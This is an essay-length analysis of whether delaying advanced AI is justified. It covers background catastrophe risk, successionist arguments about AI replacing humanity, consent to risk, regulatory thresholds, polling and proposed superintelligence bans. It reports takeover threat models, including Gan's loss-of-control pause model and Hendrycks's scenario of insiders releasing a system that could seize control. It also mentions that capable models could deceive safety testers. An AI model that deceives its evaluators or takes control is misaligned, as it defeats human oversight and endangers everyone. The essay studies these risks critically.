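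The forecasts also show why protection from nuclear war matters less on an impersonal view than it first seems. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but survivors could rebuild, and most of the long future might remain. Someone who thinks such a war would probably end civilisation for good should use a much higher b. If one in ten non-AI catastrophes of this size permanently ended civilisation, the superforecasters' b would roughly double.

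### Whether AI makes the wait more dangerous

AI could increase the risk of other catastrophes before reducing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he sees this as a reason to keep any pause short.

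In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which OpenAI's o3 model could already do by April 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled many more science students to make viruses as complex as influenza.

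Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a laboratory trial with more reassuring results. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in making a virus. Among those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from mid-2025, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters had expected AI to help, and after seeing the results they lowered their typical estimate of the yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial is good evidence that a model that does well on a virology test may not help a beginner in a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

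An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also very far from extinction. If one in a thousand such epidemics ended humanity, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add about 0.001 percentage points to b. Ord is far more worried about engineered pathogens and gives them a 3.3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the century. If AI multiplied that risk by five, his estimate of b would rise from 0.07% to about 0.2%, and a ten-year delay would have to cut AI risk by two percentage points.

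A higher b is not always a reason to build superintelligence sooner, because AI developers would be causing the increase. A delay that began before they built the dangerous models would prevent it. Once those models are widely available, a delay leaves people exposed to them, and Bostrom's worry about long pauses is stronger. Safeguards could also reverse much of the increase without superintelligence. In a scenario where AI helps half of non-experts to make influenza, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

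### Whether delay makes AI safer

A delay that doesn't reduce AI risk fails the test however low b is. A delay could even increase AI risk if less careful developers took the lead, or if companies saved up chips and then made a sudden jump. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on that figure.

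Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control. If each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance to 40%. By Gan's formula, if the research were half as productive, the pause would cut the chance to about 57%. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the chance to nearly 76%, because existing models would be in use for an extra year.

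In this scenario, an early pause could reduce the risk by 35 percentage points if safety research works and would add less than one point if it doesn't, so pausing is a good bet even for someone who doubts that the research will succeed. But Gan chose the 8.3% figure so that the modeled risk with a pause would match the AI Futures Project's own estimate of 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research is that productive and provides no independent evidence for it.

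In the same model, a late pause is much more dangerous because the systems in use by then are more capable. If developers paused just before the end and kept their strongest system running, the chance of catastrophe in the first month would be about 45% without further safety progress. Bostrom's plan to hurry towards AGI and then pause would therefore help only if developers could study the system without letting it act in the world.

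## The moral worth of AI that might replace us

*Astronomical Waste* puts safety before speed because it treats extinction as the loss of the entire future. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause that loss, but an AI system that killed everyone might settle the galaxies itself, and much of the future's value might survive if it and its successors lived good lives. Some people conclude that extinction by AI would be less bad than other kinds of extinction. Others accept successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

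The argument has five steps:

1. A being's moral worth depends on its mind, for instance on whether it can feel pleasure or have its wishes frustrated, and not on its species.
2. AI systems may come to have minds of this kind, and there could be vastly more of them than there have ever been people.
3. A universe without humans could therefore still contain a great deal of value.
4. Extinction caused by AI would then not be the loss of everything.
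5. Preventing it is therefore worth less than preventing other kinds of extinction, and justifies less delay.

The third step assumes that AI would survive human extinction. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone, power stations would fail and the computers would soon stop, unless machines could already run the economy without people. The argument therefore applies much better to loss of control than to misuse.

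Even if all five steps are right, they only weaken a reason for waiting. Someone who accepts them still needs to identify a benefit that justifies the risk, unless they think AI would make better use of the universe than humanity would.

### Barnett's objection to delay

The researcher Matthew Barnett makes the most careful version of the argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which considers AI that doesn't share human preferences from three moral perspectives. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind who has it. For them, Barnett thinks, aligning AI with human preferences is "plausibly approximately neutral", because misaligned AI systems could satisfy their own preferences instead. People who care mainly about those alive today should want aligned AI, but also want it soon, because of the cures it might bring. Only people who want the human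 species to survive for its own sake have a clear reason to support a long delay.

Barnett calls this last view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist, meaning that it favours some beings merely because of their species. He says its supporters would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, even if billions of people died early as a result, if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

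Barnett has since directed the argument at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of them defend delaying advanced AI on what sound like utilitarian grounds. He replies that their usual case relies on an unstated preference for a human future over an equally happy AI one. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that misaligned AI would be unconscious or would cause immense suffering, but says that people who call for delay rarely make that case.

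Barnett thinks human extinction would be very bad, mainly because everyone alive would die. But he thinks it would "not be far worse than the gradual death of billions" from ageing. His own case for building AI quickly therefore depends on the argument about cures, which can also favour a delay.

His charge of speciesism is hasty. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that the same people would be considerably more willing to accept aliens, so their objection to AI can't simply be loyalty to humans. They expect AI to behave worse than aliens would, though Greenblatt thinks some of this pessimism is probably mistaken. Attachment to humanity also doesn't have to be a prejudice, just as someone can want the Welsh language to survive without thinking less of people who speak Spanish.

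### Intelligence as humanity's heir

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have a different reason for accepting replacement. They believe evolution moves towards greater intelligence and that humans should not stand in its way. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who strongly opposes them, collected several of their statements in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Rich Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has said that "we should not resist succession". Asked about AI causing human extinction, he replied that it would be OK if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly told Musk that AI should replace humans.

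The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that future AI systems are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one helped to cause it, whether or not DNA is involved. AI is inheriting nearly everything it can from human culture. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson concludes that advanced AI is likely to be especially worth indulging.

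But one of Hanson's own tests for a descendant worth indulging is that it does little harm to other descendants. Human children are descendants too, and an AI system that killed them would fail this test. One reader objected that people care about particular people they know and about humanity in general, but rarely about descendants as such.

A more basic flaw in the accelerationists' argument is that even if the more intelligent species always wins, it doesn't follow that it should. Cane toads have been good at spreading across northern Australia, but that gives no one a reason to help them. And even if AI were certain to replace humanity eventually, people would still have good reason to prefer that it happen in ten thousand years rather than in ten.

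Few people are openly successionist. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When a former congressman told the audience that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*.

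### AI lives alongside human ones

A more modest view is that AI lives could add to the value of the future without replacing human ones. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) write that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both creating misaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

Someone who holds this view may want AI minds to exist one day, but has no reason to accept a risk of extinction to get them. The view also gives a reason for caution, because a company in a hurry could run millions of copies of a conscious system before anyone knew it was suffering.

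In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggest that sharing the future with humans might take very few resources from AI. They discuss "super-beneficiaries", AI minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. AI Frontiers reports that they write that total wellbeing would in the long run be much greater in a world populated by such minds. But they also describe a compromise in which the AI minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%.

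A total utilitarian who agreed to this would give up only about a ten-thousandth of the possible value. Humanity would also do well, receiving a billion stars if the resources were the 10<sup>13</sup> stars of the Virgo Supercluster. So even for a utilitarian, the value of AI lives hardly justifies letting humans die out when both could survive.

### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

Hendrycks doesn't trust utilitarians to keep to such a compromise. He compares humanity's share to a terrarium and argues that utilitarians would almost certainly choose blissful AI over humans if they had to pick one. Super-beneficiaries are a version of the "utility monster", which critics of utilitarianism invented decades ago. It turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

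He also describes how the choice might arise if voters decided to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge of society. Some utilitarians at an AI company might think this would deprive future AI minds of enormous wellbeing. They might then release a system that shared their values and could take control, even if they couldn't be sure humanity would survive. Hendrycks calls utilitarianism at AI companies an "insider threat" and thinks the US government may eventually need to block its influence.

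His figures for how many people accept extinction come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. Neither figure comes from a survey, and most AI professionals have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence.

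Hendrycks's evidence about particular people is weaker. He points to two marriages and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic to leading effective altruists, but concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. Also, many more people believe that wellbeing matters wherever it occurs than are willing to kill for it.

Several readers with ties to effective altruism replied to Hendrycks. One pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in control, because AI might feel nothing, suffer, or build a worthless future. Another objection was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, but slave owners would have disliked them too, and they would still have been wrong.

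As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes eigenism, the theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This fits how parents feel about their children. But it's hard to see how the theory would stop people from caring less about foreigners or members of another race if they felt less connected to them. People can reject the replacement of humanity without adopting eigenism, by holding that it is wrong to kill people to create happier beings.

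His scenario is still possible in principle. A utilitarian who expected AI to achieve ten times as much as humanity would, in theory, accept a high risk of extinction to put it in charge. But most people who lean towards utilitarianism also accept ordinary rules against violence and deceit, which protects everyone else. Nobody has tested whether people at an AI company under pressure would follow those rules.

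### Ruling people and replacing them

Critics of successionism sometimes count people who want AI to govern as successionists. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI safety, objects to this in *Against Against Handover*. He calls successionism "very bad" and says it is exactly what AI safety is against. Handoverism, which he finds plausible, is the view that aligned AI in power might serve human interests better than human rulers do. Someone who would vote for an honest and competent AI president doesn't necessarily want humans to disappear.

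Support for handing control to AI and acceptance of human extinction can come from very different hopes. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show how many of them would accept extinction.

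*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that leaders of other companies were criticising support for a handover to AI, a view that sources said was common inside Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Williams thinks that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Nothing in the dispute indicates that Amodei wants AI to replace humanity.

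A handover could still lead to replacement if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of for avoiding a handover is at least as likely to fail as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

### Whether AI systems have experiences

The second step of the argument holds only if AI has experiences, or at least preferences that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any current AI system has either, or whether future ones will.

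Barnett gives two main reasons for expecting advanced AI to be conscious. The first is that consciousness may not be rare if it evolved separately in humans and octopuses. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. The second is that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised systems at once.

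The octopus is better evidence about animals than about computers, since octopuses, like humans, are living things with neurons. The theories are better evidence, but none is generally accepted. The behaviour of AI models doesn't settle the question either. AI Frontiers reports early evidence that models act as if they feel pain and pleasure, but developers train them on huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so they might well act this way even if they felt nothing.

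Some philosophers think that having preferences is enough for moral worth, even without consciousness. If they are right, AI agents that pursue goals might qualify much sooner than if consciousness were required. But these philosophers then have to say which preferences count, since a thermostat acts to keep a room at 20°C and nobody thinks that opening a window wrongs the thermostat.

Even if AI is conscious, it may not be happy. A universe full of suffering machines would be worse than an empty one.

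This uncertainty is a reason to wait. Humanity can still create AI that lives well if it later discovers that this is possible, but if unconscious machines replace humanity first, nobody will be left to discover the mistake.

### What misaligned AI would do with the universe

Even if AI can be conscious and happy, a misaligned system might create very few happy minds. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano writes that people who imagine AI as humanity's children could just as accurately compare it to the companies humans create. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe while pursuing its own strange version of profit.

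Barnett replies that a mind can have a pointless goal and still enjoy achieving it. He sees no great moral difference between a person's wish for a luxury watch and an AI's wish for another paperclip. He also doubts that misaligned AI would be as alien as the AI in the paperclip example, because developers train models largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

Barnett adds that humans aren't especially good at creating happy beings. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people bring other conscious creatures into existence, they usually do so for some other purpose, such as food. Humans also want to preserve nature, and aligned AI would respect that wish, while misaligned AI might cover the same land with data centres running conscious minds. He concludes that a misaligned future could be better or worse than an aligned one by utilitarian standards, and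 sees no strong reason to expect either.

Greenblatt thinks this overlooks people or AI systems that deliberately try to create good lives. He expects almost all the value to come from them, even if they control only part of the universe's resources, because a mind designed to live as well as possible could be far better off than one that exists to do a job. They might not need to control much at first. Suppose 10% of people want vast amounts of computing power for this purpose, while the other 90% compete for status by buying rare things such as land on Earth. The 10% could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply, because the others would hardly want it.

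The value of the future then depends on whether anyone in charge wants to create good lives and agrees with us about what makes a life good. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards similar views as they reflect, but he expects less agreement with AI because current training may leave it with complicated and distorted values. Two systems that try to create good experiences might disagree so much about which experiences are good that, by one system's standards, the other achieves only a hundredth as much with the same computing power.

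Barnett disagreed, replying that happiness counts just as much when someone seeks it for selfish reasons, so an AI that makes itself happy does as much good as one that makes another AI happy. He added that a future with a few rich humans could contain less wellbeing than one with an enormous population of poorer AI minds.

This reply works only if selfish AI systems feel something and become numerous. Greenblatt suspects that current training will give AI preferences about what happens in the world rather than about its own experiences. Neither man has much evidence about the goals of a system that could take over the universe. But some humans want a future full of good lives, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would want anything similar. Human control is therefore more likely to lead to such a future, though it doesn't guarantee one.

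### How much of the value would have to survive

Let v be the value of a future run by misaligned AI, as a fraction of the value of one in which humanity survives. Extinction by AI then loses 1 − v of the future instead of all of it. If other catastrophes carry a yearly extinction risk of b, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it cuts AI risk by more than about:

b × D / (1 − v)

The table applies this to a ten-year delay, using the 0.1% yearly risk from the earlier example and the 0.008% implied by the superforecasters' estimates.

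| Share of value that survives (v) | Cut in AI risk needed if b is 0.1% | Cut needed if b is 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 0.16 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 100 points | 8 points |

Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 50% chance of being conscious, and that its future would be a fifth as good as humanity's if it were conscious, should set v at 10%. The case for delay then hardly changes. Even if v were 50%, the delay would only have to achieve twice as much as before. The argument makes a large difference only if misaligned AI's future would be nearly as good as humanity's.

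Barnett thinks it might, and that it could even do better. He acknowledges that if v were above 1, total utilitarians would have a reason to prefer that misaligned AI replace humanity. That reasoning sets no upper limit on the risk a developer may take, because it counts extinction as an improvement. Anyone who relies on it needs much stronger evidence about AI minds than anyone has. If misaligned AI would suffer, v would be negative, and a smaller cut in risk would justify the delay.

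### Killing people who already exist

The calculation covers only the value of the future and leaves out the wrong of killing eight billion people. Happier beings wouldn't cancel that wrong, just as murdering a family is no less wrong if a happier family then moves into the house. The victims would lose lives they already had, whereas an AI mind that was never created would have no complaint.

Roughly as many of today's people might die from ageing as from AI, but Barnett's comparison of the two overlooks that nobody kills those who die of old age, and that they usually leave behind other people who carry on what they cared about. These differences matter less to strict utilitarians, who judge an action only by its results, but they matter a great deal to most other people. They give those people a reason to oppose extinction by AI that doesn't depend on the value of the human species.

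Shiller defends replacement more directly than any other philosopher, but even he doesn't defend killing people. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the widely held view that it is wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, and argues that we should likewise be willing to do them great good even if it requires a small sacrifice from us. If people could design artificial beings whose lives were much better than human ones, he thinks "the good and decent thing" would be to leave the planet's resources to them.

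Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it. In his scenario, humanity dies out by having fewer children, or none, and the last people live in comfort among their artificial successors. He also assumes that designers could choose their creations' traits and make them wise, caring and emotionally stable, which amounts to assuming that alignment has been solved. An AI company that expects a substantial chance of losing control and killing everyone can't use his argument, because the replacement would be forced and alignment would be unsolved.

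### What waiting would cost future AI minds

The reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* applies to AI lives as well, so even someone who values those lives and doesn't mind whether humans survive has little reason to see every year of delay as a terrible waste. Greenblatt estimates that building AI a year earlier would increase the cosmic resources available by only one part in ten billion. On that estimate, even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that the universe's future inhabitants would be conscious and happy would far outweigh a ten-year delay. The danger of other catastrophes is a more serious reason not to wait very long.

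Greenblatt also points out that if Barnett is right about how little value humans and misaligned AI would each produce by default, both futures would lose most of the possible value. Barnett should then prefer a third option, in which humanity willingly gives most resources to an AI successor carefully designed to have good values. Building one would take time and reliable alignment methods. People could live alongside it if they kept a small share of the resources.

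Some utilitarians worry that humans who stayed in control would never agree to this and would settle permanently for a much worse future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, therefore thinks it very important to let AI make most high-stakes decisions. But he would hand over those decisions only once the systems are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested", and according to Hubinger, Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

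## Whether a company may impose this risk on everyone

Even if building advanced AI would do more good than harm on average, a company might have no right to do it. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Operating on someone who had refused would wrong them, even if the operation was likely to lengthen their life. AI developers expose eight billion people to a risk of death that hardly any of them have agreed to.

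### The taxi driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge just as it starts to rise. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, since the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the taxi driver to Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and finds three differences. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked few people or none. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver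 has.

The lack of permission is clearly a reason to object to a company imposing this risk on everyone. The larger stakes are a weaker reason, because the possible benefits are larger too. If a taxi driver takes a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car to save five minutes, a passenger with 40 years left to live gives up about five months of expected life, and no defender of AI proposes such a bad trade. A closer comparison is a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital, who should still ask the other passengers before taking the risk.

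Not knowing the probability of extinction is a reason for caution, even though the true risk could be lower than people fear. Hansson (2004) explains why in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver can say they know it is empty and still reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. He adds that for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates an extinction risk of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly mistaken and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times what the developer calculated.

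Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, when some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reminds him of this. It concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, called for more research into such risks, and was released alongside the model.

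The physicists' report is dated 1946, so its last sentence is imperfect evidence of what they thought before the test. They also had a great advantage over AI developers because they could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, whereas nobody can calculate how a new AI model will behave. They thought the danger was remote, while Hubinger puts the danger from AI at more than 10%.

Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible for the leading companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. His argument rests on the size of the risk as well as on consent. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, and thinks the companies' safety tests cannot show that it is lower, partly because a capable model could deceive its testers. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion could accept much of his argument and still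 allow the work.

Häggström doesn't say how much risk he would accept, but he discusses a 2% limit proposed by Scott Aaronson, who hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### Three accounts of permissible risk

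Philosophers disagree about when one person may endanger another, and what their theories permit depends on the level of risk. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction in the next decade is close to 10%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun's estimate of extinction risk as below 0.01%.

On the expected-benefit view, a risk is permissible if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. A 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide every five days. If advanced AI would prevent most deaths, delaying it by even a week to remove that risk would not be worthwhile for people alive today. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years' worth, so it would be permissible only if waiting could not make AI much safer. Someone who counts future generations would accept a longer delay. If other catastrophes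 carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, removing a 0.01% risk from AI would justify waiting about five weeks, and removing a 10% risk would justify waiting about a century.

A common objection is that this account ignores who takes the risk and who gains from it. *Risk Ethics* points out that it draws no moral distinction between endangering yourself for some advantage and endangering someone else for the same advantage. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account implies that exposing one person to a 90% chance of death is better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 instead of 1. Many people would find that unfair to the one person.

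**Rights and consent.** On a second account, everyone has a right not to be endangered without their agreement. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm would violate such a right. If any chance does, nobody may drive through a town without permission from everyone who lives there. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with two ways to avoid this result: setting a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and allowing risks but requiring compensation. Nozick doubted that a threshold could be justified, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

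Nobody could be compensated for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the compensation. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair, and it is hard to think of a clearer example of such harm than the death of everyone.

A 10% chance of killing someone would exceed any plausible threshold for acceptable risk. A 0.01% chance is harder to judge, because it is roughly an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, and drivers impose that risk on one another without asking. But road accidents leave survivors who can compensate the victims' families and make the roads safer. A defender of rights could therefore reject even a 0.01% risk of extinction without having to support a ban on cars.

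Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand the issue. He thinks companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because successful AI would transform work and the rest of society.

**Fair shares of risk and benefit.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Hansson's proposal that people have a right not to be endangered, but that other considerations can override it. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to drive in return.

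AI development is not yet such a system. A farmer in Malawi cannot expose Anthropic's shareholders to a comparable danger, has no say in how the company tests its models, and has no claim on its profits. Airline passengers also depend on manufacturers and regulators to keep them safe, but strong institutions hold those manufacturers to account. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, finds that similar protections for AI are new or missing, which leaves the people at risk with little recourse.

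With a 0.01% risk, a fair system seems achievable if everyone could get the new medicines and a share of the wealth. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund to share this wealth, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. With a 10% risk, a share of the profits would not be enough, though very long lives for everyone might be. Even then, people could reasonably object if slower development would bring them most of the same benefits at a much lower risk.

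### What regulators accept for aircraft and reactors

Regulators have had to decide how much danger other industries may impose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the limits for aircraft and British nuclear plants. The last row of the table is a safety goal set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
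| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public, "unacceptable" above this level | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| UK nuclear | The same, "broadly acceptable" below this level | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| US nuclear | Prompt death of an average person near a plant in a reactor accident | 0.1% of that person's risk from other accidents |

The aviation limit applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim is fewer than one accident per 10 million flight-hours, and that a large aircraft has perhaps 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal one. Dividing the overall risk among them gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each. At the overall rate, someone who flew 100 hours a year for ten years would face a total risk of 0.01%. Reaching a 10% risk would take more than a century of continuous flight.

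Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. A risk of 0.01% over a decade is 0.001% a year, between the two British limits.

Those limits cover the death of one person, but there are good reasons to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an advisory committee proposed in 1980 to give extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths. In 1976 the committee had suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for an accident about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Extinction would kill tens of millions of times as many people as such a crash.

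The committee's 1980 goal for a large fuel melt was looser, at one in 10,000 (0.01%) per reactor-year. That doesn't show that regulators would accept a 0.01% chance of mass death, because fuel can melt without killing anyone if the containment around the reactor holds. The committee set a separate limit on large releases for that reason.

Advanced AI might bring much greater benefits than a power station, which would justify accepting more risk. The NRC accounts for benefits by comparing nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, and aims for a risk no higher than theirs. A similar rule for AI would compare racing to build superintelligence with slower development, or with narrower AI that could deliver many of the same cures.

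No regulator has set a comparable limit for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm as an unsolved problem. Companies have mostly set limits on dangerous abilities. According to Häggström, OpenAI's first framework rated models from low to critical on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Engineers can use such ratings to decide when to add safeguards, but the public can't learn from them what chance of extinction the company is willing to take.

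### What the public says it wants

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In October, 64% called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

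CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the US had to develop it faster than China. Many people therefore want both a slowdown and a US lead, which may be possible only if China slows down too.

Support is higher for a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September and found 68% in favour, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 25% against. The two polls are compatible, because someone can oppose superintelligence and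 still want to use AI like today's. But the firm asked about the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

Few voters trust the companies to decide for them. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters that the advocacy group Demand Progress published in December 2025, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In October 2026 an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

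None of these polls asked people to weigh a stated chance of extinction against longer lives, so they can't show what risk people would accept. They also covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk. Still, they don't support the idea that the public has tacitly agreed to full-speed development.

### Proposed bans

On 3 September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force companies to dissolve. The US would seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

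What the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That definition would ban much of what developers call advanced AI, and perhaps some models already on sale. A press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions would also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity.

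Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One supporter, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

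*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a call by Hinton and another AI pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. This explicitly makes public consent a condition for lifting the ban, though someone would still have to decide how to measure it.

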